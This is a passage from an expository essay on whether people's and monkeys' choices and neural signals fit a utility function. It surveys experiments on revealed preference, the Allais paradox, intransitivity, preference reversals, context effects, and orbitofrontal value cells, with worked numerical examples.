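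But people can score high without having sensible preferences. Someone who put every point into the same account would score 1, even though both accounts were equally likely to pay and that account was often the more expensive one. To detect this, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with a mirror image in which the two accounts were swapped. The average score fell to 0.733.

People may be consistent because they follow a simple rule. Someone who always puts equal amounts in both accounts never violates GARP, and she can do this without valuing any other division.

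### Monkeys trading juice

In *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility compatible with basic principles*, Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017) had two rhesus monkeys choose between two bundles, each containing two drinks. They kept one bundle fixed. In the other, they added 0.1 ml of one drink and varied the amount of the second until the monkey chose each bundle half the time. One monkey would give up about 0.2 ml of blackcurrant juice for 0.1 ml of grape.

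The researchers found 921 such points of indifference and joined those of equal value into curves. The curves on any one map never crossed, as a utility function requires. Curves fitted to some of the points also predicted 228 new ones, with an average error of 0.02 to 0.04 ml. When the monkeys chose between bundles from different curves, they violated transitivity in at most 13% of trials on average, and usually less often than they contradicted their own direct preferences. Adding a third bundle did not change which of the original two they preferred.

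These are statistical preferences, because a monkey counts as preferring whichever bundle it chooses more than half the time. In *Making sense of monkey business*, Allen, Dziewulski and Rehbeck (2021) reanalysed an experiment in which three capuchins traded tokens for apple slices and other treats at two sets of prices. When each round of trading was treated as a separate choice, two of the three monkeys violated utility maximization. But their average choices were consistent, like those of the worms Katzen and colleagues tested. The choices also fitted a random utility model, in which the utility function varies.

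Experiments on people usually record one choice per budget, so their choices are judged by the stricter standard. The two kinds of study therefore don't show that monkeys are as consistent as people. The looser standard is still the right one for testing Wu and Glimcher's theory, because the theory predicts noisy choices.

### The Allais paradox

GARP requires only that some utility function fit the choices. Expected utility theory also requires independence, which the economist Maurice Allais challenged in 1953 with two choices.

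| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Choice 2 | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Many people take A in the first choice and B in the second. Let nothing have a utility of 0. Taking A in the first choice then implies

u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.89 u($1m), so 0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m)

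Taking B in the second implies

0.10 u($5m) > 0.11 u($1m)

No utilities can satisfy both inequalities. The two choices differ only in what A and B both pay with 89% probability, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. By independence, this shared part should not affect which option a person prefers.

The pattern is not universal. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) examined 81 experiments and called the finding "fragile". The pattern is most likely when the prizes are large and hypothetical, and when the middle prize is close to the top one. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) found that a related pattern also depends on the design of the experiment. In that pattern, people take a guaranteed 3,000 but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000.

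Noise can produce part of that second pattern without a violation of independence. Suppose the certain 3,000 has higher expected utility, and a noisy chooser takes it 88% of the time. Dividing all the probabilities by four also divides the gap in expected utility by four. On a standard model of noise, she would then take the 3,000 gamble only 62% of the time. But noise alone would not make her choose the other gamble more than half the time.

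In *Risky choice*, Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022) gave three rhesus monkeys 36 tests each, half of them built like Allais's choices. After every choice, the monkeys received 0, 0.25 or 0.5 ml of a drink. Outright reversals occurred in only 9 of the 108 tests, and 8 of those went in the opposite direction to Allais's. The monkeys had made tens of thousands of choices between such gambles, and the researchers suggest that this experience kept reversals rare.

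Smaller shifts in preference were more common, appearing in 22 of the 54 tests built like Allais's. Noise alone should not cause such shifts in these tests, so the monkeys did violate independence, but 17 of the 22 shifts also went in the opposite direction to Allais's. A model trained on the monkeys' choices predicted the direction of the shift in 32 of 39 human studies, though always guessing the most common direction would have been right in at least two thirds of them. Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys*, also found that the two species made comparable choices.

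### Do people choose in circles?

Violations of transitivity would be more damaging than violations of independence, because someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no ranking of the three. In 1969 Amos Tversky tried to produce such cycles with five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| 2 | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| 3 | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| 4 | 10/24 | $4.25 |
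| 5 | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Tversky showed the chances as shaded parts of a circle, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. A person who ignores small differences in probability will choose the larger prize and prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 5. But the difference in probability between 1 and 5 is easy to see, so she may prefer 5 to 1 because it is more likely to win. Tversky picked eight students who had shown signs of this circular pattern in a preliminary session and had them choose between each pair twenty times. He reported that several of them did show it.

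Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 and found a significant violation of transitivity in only one of the eight students. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober raised the deeper objection that a person whose ranking varies can seem to choose in circles even if every ranking is transitive. Suppose she ranks three gambles A, B, C on a third of occasions, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. She will choose A over B two thirds of the time, and B over C and C over A just as often.

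No transitive ranking can include all three of those preferences, so any mixture of rankings must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

In this example the sum is exactly 2. Regenwetter and colleagues reviewed Tversky's data and more than twenty other studies, and found that many of the supposed circles were compatible with mixtures of transitive rankings. The evidence for intransitive preferences is therefore weaker than textbooks once suggested. But passing this test is poor evidence that a person has a stable utility function, because someone who tossed a coin for every choice would have a sum of 1.5 and would also pass.

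### Choosing and naming a price

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a larger and more reliable inconsistency. One bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Another offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. People often chose the safer bet but set a higher selling price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people set a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

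The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careless answers or poor incentives caused the reversals. In 1979 they repeated the experiment with real money and better controls, and the reversals remained. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced most reversals to people overpricing the long shot, and only about a tenth to intransitive preferences. People seem to give more weight to the dollar prize when they have to answer in dollars.

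Slovic and others concluded that people often have no existing preference to report, and construct one when asked. In an experiment that Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published in 2003, students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers, said whether they would pay that many dollars for various products, and then bid for them. Students with digits in the top fifth bid an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth bid about $16. But within each group, students bid more for the better of two similar products, so an economist who saw only one student's bids might have found them consistent.

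This is good evidence against a utility that is stored in the brain and stays the same whatever the question. It is weaker evidence against Padoa-Schioppa's good-based model, in which the brain computes values at the moment of choice, because the question could affect how the brain weighs a bet's attributes. But the long shot would then have one value when people choose and another when they set a price, which is a problem for a realist because neither is obviously its utility.

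### The similarity effect

Adding an option can also change a preference. Sripada gives the example of an employer with two job candidates. A has a good personality but a weak work ethic, B has the reverse, and people like them about equally. A third candidate, S, is much like A, with a slightly better personality and a slightly weaker work ethic. When S is added, the share of people choosing A falls sharply, while the share choosing B hardly changes. Walasek and Brown object that a common currency would fix how much personality makes up for a given lack of work ethic, so adding S should not raise B's share relative to A's.

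*Multi-attribute decision field theory* explains the effect by shifts in attention. At each moment the employer considers one attribute and compares the candidates on it, and each candidate's advantage or disadvantage adds to a running total. Suppose that A scores 80 for personality and 40 for work ethic, B scores 40 and 80, and S scores 82 and 38. If a candidate's advantage is their score minus the average of the other two, each moment of attention adds these amounts:

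| Attribute in focus | A | B | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | +19 | −41 | +22 |
| Work ethic | −19 | +41 | −22 |

In the full theory, the employer decides when one total reaches a threshold. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose instead that she decides after seven moments and that her attention falls on the attributes at random.

1. Half the time, she spends more moments on work ethic than on personality. If the split is four to three, B ends on +41, A on −19 and S on −22, so she picks B.
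2. The other half of the time, personality gets more attention. With a split of four to three, S ends on +22, A on +19 and B on −41.
3. S and A are so close that noise in the totals often decides between them, so each wins about a quarter of the time overall.

Without S, A and B would each have won half the time. Adding S therefore roughly halves A's share and leaves B's alone.

This effect is a problem for a fixed utility function, but not for every random utility model. An employer who cared mainly about personality on half of all days and mainly about work ethic on the rest would show the same pattern. In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported a different context effect that is harder to explain this way. When they added an option clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B, A's share rose. Under a random utility model, adding an option cannot increase an existing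 option's share.

### Divisive normalization

Glimcher and his colleagues proposed another way in which a third option could affect choice. In *divisive normalization*, which neuroscientists first studied in the senses, a cell's response to one thing is divided by a measure of everything present. For an option with value V_i among n options, the firing rate is

R_i = K V_i / (σ + V_1 + V_2 + … + V_n)

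where K sets the scale of the rates and σ is a constant. Suppose K is 100, σ is 2, an apple is worth 10 and a pear 8. A plum worth 5 then joins the menu.

| Menu | Apple | Pear | Plum | Gap between apple and pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, pear | 50 | 40 | – | 10 |
| Apple, pear, plum | 40 | 32 | 20 | 8 |

The apple still has the highest rate, so a brain without noise would choose it from either menu. But if each rate varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10, the apple's signal exceeds the pear's 76% of the time on the short menu and 71% on the long one. A better third option should therefore make people worse at choosing between the other two. This prediction assumes the noise arises after the division. If the noise is already in the values, the division shrinks it along with the gap between the apple and the pear, and the plum makes no difference.

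In 2013 Kenway Louie, Mel Khaw and Glimcher reported the predicted effect in people choosing snacks and monkeys choosing juice. The more valuable the third option was, the less reliably they chose the better of the other two. But in 2020 Sebastian Gluth and colleagues found no such effect in two preregistered experiments, one of them a direct replication. People looked more at the third option when it was valuable, and Gluth's team attributed the choices to attention. Louie, Glimcher and Ryan Webb replied that normalization does influence such decisions. A 2014 study by Bolton Chau and colleagues had found the opposite effect, with more accurate choices when the third option was better. So far, choices provide little support for normalization, though it could still occur in neurons if most of the noise arises before it.

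### Does a value mechanism survive the violations?

Sripada replies that all such findings refute the economists' axiomatic utility function but not a mechanistic currency, which can value the same option differently in different contexts.

This is logically correct, but it creates two problems. In decision field theory, A's total depends on who else has applied, so it is not value as Hayden and Niv define it. The good-based model also explained transitive choices by giving each option a value that does not depend on the others. A realist who lets an option's value depend on the other options can't also use that explanation.

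The similarity effect doesn't favour a value mechanism over its rivals, either. Suppose the employer picks one attribute at random and hires whoever is best on it, tossing a coin if two candidates seem equal. She will choose B half the time and A and S each a quarter of the time, without keeping a total for any candidate.

Decision field theory, unlike the one-attribute rule, predicts that someone who starts out leaning towards what she already has will often keep it when rushed, and that she is more likely to choose a better option if she takes longer. A LessWrong post, *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, builds the theory up from expected utility in stages, adding fluctuating attention, a running total, a threshold and an initial leaning. The post presents the theory as a reason not to attribute utility functions to people, but the theory still assumes fixed payoffs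 for the outcomes, as the post notes, so utilities of a kind remain part of the process.

The most distinctive prediction concerns where in the brain a bias arises. Shi, Ballesta and colleagues (2022), in *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, studied two monkeys that tended to favour whichever of two juices came second. The monkeys might have valued a juice more because it came second, or they might have valued it the same and compared the two values in a biased way. Both explanations predict the same choices, so a theory of choices alone can't distinguish them.

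Shi and colleagues recorded from cells in the orbitofrontal cortex over 241 sessions. The cells that encoded each offer's value showed no sign of the bias, which appeared only in the activity they attribute to the comparison. Judged by the values those cells encoded, the bias was a mistake that left the monkeys with less valuable juice than they could have had. The monkeys also chose less accurately when the offers came one after the other, and here the value signals themselves were weaker, though the statistical evidence for this was borderline.

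In an as-if model, the bias cannot count as a mistake, because the values are inferred from the same choices. If the brain instead used a heuristic without values, we would need another explanation for why one group of cells showed the bias and another did not. The argument depends on whether Shi and colleagues are right about what the cells represent, but it does mean that the mechanism predicts more than the choices themselves.

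### Does prospect theory still contain utilities?

Prospect theory fitted the monkeys' gambles better than expected utility did in the study by Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues. It replaces each probability p with a weight w(p). For a gamble that pays a top prize with probability p₃ and a middle prize with probability p₂, and otherwise nothing, the value is

u(middle) × [w(p₂ + p₃) − w(p₃)] + u(top) × w(p₃)

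This can explain Allais's choices. Suppose someone's u is 1 for $5 million and 0.9 for $1 million, and she gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.18, an 11% chance 0.19 and a 99% chance 0.95. In the first choice, A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 0.9 × (0.95 − 0.18) + 0.18, or about 0.87, so she takes A. In the second, A is worth 0.9 × 0.19, or about 0.17, and B is worth 0.18, so she takes B.

The theory gives up independence but keeps continuity, as Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026) point out in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*. Each gamble therefore still has a numerical value, and no prize is infinitely better than another. According to *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom*, monkeys' choices satisfy continuity because the animals systematically trade the size of a reward against its probability.

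The weighted total is better called subjective value, because it is not an expected utility. The numbers for single outcomes could more reasonably be called utilities, since they still measure how much better one prize is than another. But prospect theory counts outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, so a $100 bonus can have a positive number for someone who expected nothing and a negative one for someone who expected $200.

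The choice of theory also affects the measurements. The traveller who was indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff gave Bangkok a utility of 0.75. But if she gives a 3/4 chance a weight of only 0.64, the same choice implies a utility of 0.64. A neuroscientist looking for cells that encode how much she likes Bangkok would need to know how she weighs probabilities to determine which utility the cells' activity should match.

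## Whether brain signals behave as utility should

A choice between two known amounts of juice involves no probabilities, so an experimenter can work out what the juices are worth to a monkey without a theory of how it weighs risk. In a study published in 2006, Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad used such choices to look for value cells in the OFC. Coloured squares on a screen showed the type of juice and the number of drops on each side, and the monkeys chose by moving their eyes. The researchers recorded from more than 900 cells during the task.

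### Three groups of cells

*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) reports that the recordings included the three groups of cells in the good-based model: offer value cells, which signalled the value of one of the two juices on offer; chosen value cells, which signalled the value of whichever juice the monkey took; and taste cells, which signalled which juice it took but not how much. Later papers call the taste cells "chosen juice" cells.

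These three quantities explained the cells' activity better than the others the researchers tried, including the total value of the two offers and the difference between them. A cell whose activity tracked the value of apple juice fired at the same rate whether the juice was on the left or the right.

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad then offered monkeys pairs drawn from three drinks. In 2008 they reported that a cell encoding the value of apple juice responded the same way whether the alternative was grape juice or water, a property they called *menu invariance*. The good-based model depends on this property to explain transitive choices, and Hayden and Niv include it in what they mean by value.

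Offer value cells are weaker evidence for a utility signal than chosen value cells are. Within a session, the value of a grape juice offer rises in proportion to the number of drops, so a cell that tracked the amount of grape juice would respond just like one that tracked its value. Chosen value cells are harder to explain as tracking amount, because they respond equally to amounts of different juices that the animal values equally.

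Later experiments varied more than flavour and amount. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review studies in which the activity of OFC cells also depended on how long a monkey would have to wait for its juice, how likely the juice was and how much effort it required. In one of them, Karli Watson and Michael Platt let male macaques give up some juice to look at pictures of female hindquarters. The cells' activity matched the exchange rate between juice and pictures shown by the animals' choices. Comparing juice with pictures gives better evidence for a common currency than comparing two drinks.

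The results differ in rodents. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that in rats, one group of OFC cells responds to the amount of food and another to the delay, so no cell seems to combine the two into a value. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* does report cells that represent the values of individual options, the chosen value and the choice itself, but these cells represented options by their location. Rodent OFC may not correspond to monkey OFC, or the tasks may have been too different to compare.

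### A scale that changes with the options

In 1999 Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz reported results that seemed to contradict menu invariance. Their monkeys liked raisins best, then apple, then cereal, and worked for two of these foods in each block of trials. Some OFC cells responded strongly to apple when the other food was cereal, but only weakly when it was raisins. The cells' responses seemed to reflect which food was better in the current pair.

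A cell like that is a poor candidate for a common currency. It doesn't encode a value for apple independent of the other food, so its response to apple in one block can't be compared with its response to cereal in another. It also doesn't encode how much better one food is than the other, which a chooser needs to know when the options are risky.

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai prefer another interpretation, *range adaptation*, in which a cell's firing reflects the amount of value, but on a scale that adjusts to the values currently on offer. Suppose raisins are worth 10, apple 6 and cereal 2. The table compares a cell that registers only rank with one whose firing rises from zero to its maximum as value rises from zero to that of the best food in the block.

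| Foods in the block | Response to the better food | Response to the worse food, rank only | Response to the worse food, adjusted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raisins and apple | 100% | Low | 60% |
| Apple and cereal | 100% | Low | 33% |

Both cells respond more to apple once the raisins are gone, which is what Tremblay and Schultz found. But only the second cell's response to the worse food depends on how much worse it is. Experiments that varied the amount of juice support range adaptation. OFC cells began to adjust from one trial to the next, but took at least 10 to 20 trials to adjust fully.

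If cells for different goods adjust separately, however, their firing rates are no longer comparable. Suppose each group of offer value cells can add up to 20 pulses per second to its background rate. Grape offers range from zero to two drops, so each drop adds 10 pulses. Apple offers range from zero to five drops, so each drop adds 4. One drop of grape then adds as many pulses as two and a half drops of apple. If the experimenter then offers up to ten drops of apple, each drop adds only 2 pulses, and one drop of grape matches five of apple. A brain that compared the two rates directly would now value grape juice twice as highly relative to apple, even though only the range of apple offers had changed.

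Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, tested whether monkeys make this mistake. In 220 sessions, they doubled or halved the range of one juice partway through. If the animals had compared uncorrected firing rates, the relative value of the juices would have differed by a factor of two between the two parts. Instead, the ratio of the relative values in the two parts averaged 1.006.

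Some later stage must therefore correct for the range. Rustichini and colleagues suggest that the connections leading out of the value cells change in strength. In the example, each extra apple pulse would count as a quarter of a drop at first and as half a drop after the change. The behavioural result shows that some correction happens, but not that it happens this way.

Adjusting a cell's scale to the range of offers reduces errors, even if a later stage undoes the adjustment. Suppose random noise shifts a cell's rate by 4 pulses. When apple offers run up to five drops, each drop adds 4 pulses, so the noise causes an error of one drop. On a fixed scale that ran up to 100 drops, each drop would add only 0.2 pulses, and the same noise would cause an error of 20 drops. Rustichini and colleagues prove that, for cells with straight-line responses, adapting to the range gives the chooser the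 highest expected payoff, even with the later correction.

They also found that responses were close to a straight line on average, although individual cells showed some curvature. Choices between juices could not have shown this. A curve that used most of a cell's range for small offers, which were the most common, would have conveyed more information. Rustichini and colleagues suggest that straight-line responses may make it easier to choose transitively.

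Hayden and Niv object that even a scale of ranks should not change with the options under comparison, and they think many supposed value signals fail this requirement. Range adaptation alone does not rule out a utility function, however. Utility has no fixed unit, so a brain could stretch its scale for all goods at once without changing any choice. But the cells for each juice stretch their scale separately. A pulse from an apple cell and a pulse from a grape cell are therefore in different units, and a common currency can exist only after the correction.

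Recordings from people show both kinds of signal. In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*, epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains repeatedly stated what snacks were worth to them. Activity at many sites, including some in the OFC, rose with the value of the snack. At other OFC sites, the signal also depended on the value of the snacks the patient had seen earlier. Fixed and adjusted scales might therefore coexist.

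### Brain imaging in people

Surgeons can place electrodes only in patients who need them, so most human evidence comes from fMRI. In 2013 Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable combined 206 published studies and looked for brain regions where the reported peaks of activity clustered more than expected by chance. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum rose with value, both when people were choosing and when they received an outcome, and for money as well as other rewards such as food. The anterior insula, a region within a deep fold on the side of the brain, responded to both very good and very bad outcomes, which suggests that its activity reflects arousal or importance rather than value.

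Imaging studies have tested a wide range of goods. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai list studies of trade-offs between money and food, between money and delay, and between the probability and number of electric shocks. One study used imaginary rescues that differed in the number of lives at risk and the chance of saving them. All of these studies found signals related to value in the central or medial part of the OFC.

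But brain imaging cannot show that money and food share a scale at the level of cells. Each point in an image averages over many cells, so separate groups of money cells and food cells in the same place would look like one common signal. Averaging may also hide opposing responses. Some OFC cells fire more as value rises and others fire less, so their effects should partly cancel out, yet the imaging signal reliably rises. A meta-analysis of reported peaks would also be biased by any tendency to publish results in the expected places.

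Human value signals also tend to lie closer to the midline than the cells recorded in monkeys. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai find this puzzling because the two areas have different connections and few links with each other. The scanner's signal from the central OFC is often weak or distorted, so studies may miss activity there. Near the midline, value-related activity may be mixed up with activity related to bodily responses such as a faster heartbeat.

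Signals related to value also appear in many other parts of the brain, and Stott and Redish subtitled their commentary "An Embarrassment of Riches?" If activity in many areas varies with value, we can't tell from that variation alone which area, if any, a person uses to choose.

### Dopamine and marginal utility

A stricter test is to measure an animal's utility function and see whether a neural signal follows its shape. William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Schultz did this with two monkeys in 2014. They found the amount of juice that each monkey valued as much as an even chance of a small or a large amount, and assigned it a utility halfway between the utilities of those two amounts. They repeated this with new pairs of amounts to build up a curve. It was steepest in the middle, because the monkeys liked risk when the amounts were small and avoided it when they were large. The curve predicted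 how the monkeys would value new gambles.

The researchers then recorded from dopamine neurons, which respond to the reward prediction error. The two prizes in each gamble always differed by the same amount of juice, but different gambles used different parts of the curve. Suppose the utilities are as follows.

| Equally likely prizes | Utilities | Error on getting the larger prize, in juice | Error in utility |
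|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.4 ml | 0.02 or 0.20 | 0.15 ml | 0.09 |
| 0.5 or 0.8 ml | 0.32 or 0.76 | 0.15 ml | 0.22 |
| 0.9 or 1.2 ml | 0.86 or 1.00 | 0.15 ml | 0.07 |

Dopamine neurons would respond equally to the larger prize in all three gambles if they measured the amount of juice, but most in the second if they measured utility. Stauffer and colleagues found that the responses depended on the steepness of the utility curve, which economists call *marginal utility*.

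This is among the best evidence that a brain signal has the properties of a cardinal utility. The researchers derived the utility curve from choices under risk, and the neurons' responses matched the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. Neurons reaching their maximum firing rate would not produce this pattern, because the prediction errors were all the same size in millilitres.

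That experiment varied only the amount of juice. In a related study the same year, the three researchers gave monkeys food and drink rewards that differed in type, amount and risk. The monkeys' choices were transitive, and their dopamine responses followed how much the animal valued each reward. The signal therefore seems to represent different kinds of reward on one scale.

But dopamine responses of this kind are mainly associated with learning. They are evidence that the brain has something like r̂, a measure of how good outcomes are, but not that it chooses by comparing utilities, since a policy learner would need them too.

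### Axioms for a prediction error

Researchers usually test for a prediction error signal by fitting a particular learning model to the data. If the fit is poor, the signal may not be a prediction error, or the model may have had the wrong learning rate. The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean avoided this ambiguity by working out conditions that *every* prediction error signal must satisfy, much as GARP covers every increasing utility function.

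In 2010 Robb Rutledge, Dean, Caplin and Glimcher applied the conditions to people in a scanner, who played lotteries in which they could win or lose $5 at various odds. A reward prediction error has to obey three rules:

1. Winning produces more activity than losing, whatever the odds were.
2. The better the odds of winning were, the less activity either result produces.
3. A certain win and a certain loss produce the same activity, because neither is a surprise.

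Activity in the striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex, the amygdala and the posterior cingulate cortex satisfied the conditions. Activity in the anterior insula did not, so no model of this kind can describe it, whatever its learning rate. Rutledge and colleagues suggested that the insula responds to how striking a result is, whether good or bad. This fits the meta-analysis by Bartra and colleagues.

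The test is valuable because a signal can correlate with prediction error and still fail it. However, it shows less about utility than the experiment on marginal utility did. It used only two prizes, so there was only one gap in utility, and it could not show whether the signal reflects the relative sizes of different gaps.

### The continuity axiom in the amygdala

Grabenhorst and colleagues tested whether cells in the amygdala conform to continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Continuity requires that some gamble between a large and a small drink be exactly as good as a medium drink. The amygdala lies deep in the temporal lobe and exchanges signals with the OFC.

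Suppose a monkey can have 0.4 ml of juice for certain, or a gamble that gives 0.6 ml if it wins and 0.05 ml if it loses. The two options give the same amount on average when the chance of winning is about 64%. The two monkeys in the study liked risk, so one of them might be indifferent between the options at 50%. A cell that followed the average amount of juice would respond equally to both options at 64%, while one that followed their value to this monkey would do so at 50%. The researchers could therefore compare the chance of winning at which each cell responded equally with the chance at which the monkey was indifferent.

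In one task, the monkeys saw a picture that showed the probability of a reward, then another that showed its size, and made no choice. Of 156 cells, 27 responded to probability, 39 to size and 10 to both. The researchers then picked three gambles for each monkey: one it liked less than a guaranteed amount of juice, one it liked equally and one it liked more. Average activity was lower for the first gamble than for the guaranteed juice, about the same for the second and higher for the third. Activity matched preference less well when the researchers substituted a guaranteed amount from a different comparison or from the other monkey.

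Most of these cells tracked only probability or only size, so the analysis compared the standardized responses of different cells. Recordings the team had made for an earlier study provide a better test of individual cells. In that study the monkeys did choose between two options, which appeared one after the other. While the first option was on the screen, 28 of 233 cells responded to both its probability and its size. In 16 of those 28, the cell's indifference point rose and fell with the monkey's across different pairs of options.

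On average, the cells' indifference points differed from the monkeys' by less than one percentage point. But individual comparisons varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29 points, so few cells alone would have been a reliable guide to a monkey's indifference point. If a monkey was indifferent at 50%, for example, a cell's indifference point would often have been anywhere between about 20% and 80%.

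*Reliable population code for subjective economic value from heterogeneous neuronal signals* applied the same kind of test to the OFC, with a similar result. Single cells were inconsistent, but their combined signal matched the monkeys' choices well. Wu and Glimcher's theory allows for this, but the name "value cell" is misleading if it suggests that one cell contains the value of an option.

Grabenhorst and colleagues acknowledge that obeying the axiom is not enough to show that cells encode subjective value, because any cell that fires more for both larger and likelier rewards will have some indifference point. The evidence that they do is that their responses agreed with each monkey's own preferences. The researchers did not test whether the cells weight probabilities as prospect theory describes, which would have required using more probabilities.

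The results suggest that the amygdala combines probability and size mainly when the animal has to choose. This differs from Padoa-Schioppa and Cai's proposal that OFC cells compute the value of any good that matters to the animal at the time, whether or not the animal has to choose. If amygdala cells compute value only when a decision is coming, that fits better with Hayden and Niv's view that brains can calculate values but don't do so by default.

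### Do the signals add up?

Hayden and Niv propose a further test. If cells represent value as a quantity, their response to two offers together should equal their response to a single offer worth as much as the pair. Suppose a cell fires 5 times per second when nothing is offered, and 2 more times per second for each unit of value. It fires at 11 for a piece of apple worth 3 and at 15 for a raisin worth 5. If the monkey treats the two together as equal to eight drops of water, each worth 1, the cell should fire at 21 for either offer. Adding the rates for the apple and the raisin would wrongly give 26, because it counts the background rate twice.

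The experimenter must use the subject's choices to check that the pair is worth 8. Two foods may be worth less together than the sum of their separate values, because each further bite is worth less than the last, or they may be worth more, because they go well together. The test is demanding because a cell that registered only the better item, or only the order of preference, would fail it.

Shizgal and Conover found this kind of addition in rats' choices between sugar and brain stimulation, but they did not test value cells. Recordings from monkeys choosing between bundles of two juices come closer to such a test. A curve of equally good bundles may run from mostly blackcurrant juice to mostly grape juice, and a value cell should respond equally to every bundle on it. Such a curve ends at a bundle with only one juice, so comparing that bundle with a mixed one would be Hayden and Niv's test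 for two drinks.

Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, studied what happens when an animal's needs change. As the monkeys drank both juices, they tired of grape juice faster than of blackcurrant. According to *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons*, a summary on Schultz's website, the monkeys gradually gave up less blackcurrant juice for the same amount of grape, and the cells' responses shifted in the same way.

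Suppose that at first 1 ml of grape is worth 2 ml of blackcurrant, and later only 1 ml. The value of each bundle, in millilitres of blackcurrant, is then:

| Bundle | Value at first | Value after drinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 ml blackcurrant, 0.2 ml grape | 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 |
| 0.2 ml blackcurrant, 0.3 ml grape | 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.8 | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 |

A value cell should initially respond equally to the two bundles and later respond more to the first, even though the pictures and the amounts of juice stay the same. A cell that measured the amount of grape juice would not change its response. These results are therefore better evidence than the original experiment could provide that offer value cells encode value rather than the amount of juice.

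But they don't fully answer Hayden and Niv, because both rewards were drinks, which may share taste pathways and satisfy the same thirst. To test for a universal scale, an experimenter would have to combine goods as different as juice and safety, or food and company, and show that the same cells respond to their total value.

### What else the signals could be

Hayden and Niv point out that signals that correlate with value may instead represent attention, planned actions, vigour or preference. Good experiments can rule out some of these explanations.

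Attention is hard to separate from value because animals look at what they want. Most recordings come from monkeys that have to stare at a fixed point. When monkeys can look around freely, many OFC cells respond to where the animal is looking, and some cells respond more strongly to a picture's value when the animal looks near the picture. An option's signal can therefore change while its value stays the same, though this doesn't mean that the cells represent attention instead of value.

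*Vigour* is the energy with which an animal acts. A monkey that expects a large reward may lick, tense its muscles and respond faster. In 2004 Matthew Roesch and Carl Olson separated vigour from value by threatening monkeys with a penalty as well as promising a reward. A large penalty makes the situation worse but gives the animal more reason to try hard. Cells in the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, fired more for both larger rewards and larger penalties. OFC cells fired more for larger rewards and less for larger penalties, as value signals should. Grabenhorst and colleagues also checked whether licking could explain their amygdala results. Of 48 cells with enough data, nine responded to reward size before the researchers accounted for licking, and eight did afterwards.

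A cell may also represent the *identity* of an outcome, such as its flavour, as the taste cells in the original juice experiment do. A cell that responded to grape flavour, and more strongly to larger amounts of it, could look like an offer value cell unless satiety or some other change altered the juice's value.

Slow changes during an experiment can also produce false value signals. In 2018 Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Yonatan Loewenstein re-examined the evidence for cells that represent the learned values of actions. Both a learned value and a neuron's firing rate can drift over many trials, and two unrelated quantities that drift will often appear to be related. When they applied standard methods to recordings from unrelated experiments, they wrongly identified many cells as representing action values. They also showed that a cell involved in learning a policy could be mistaken for a value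 cell. Drift is less of a problem for the juice experiments, because the offers there change at random from trial to trial.

### A map of the task

Robert Wilson, Yuji Takahashi, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and Niv proposed in 2014 that the OFC represents where an animal is in a task. In the language of reinforcement learning, it identifies the current state, including features that the animal can't see and has to remember or infer. A diner who has ordered soup and one who hasn't may see the same empty table, but only the first should expect soup to arrive. On this *task-map* account, the OFC distinguishes the two situations, and other parts of the brain can learn a value or an action for each.

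Nicolas Schuck and colleagues, including Niv, tested the idea in people in 2016. Participants saw overlaid pictures of a face and a house and judged whether one of them was old or young. Which one to judge depended on the previous trials, so they had to remember what they had just done. The task had 16 states, many of which looked the same on the screen. The researchers could identify parts of the current state from activity in the OFC. None of the pictures was worth more than another, so a region that represented only value would not be expected to distinguish them.

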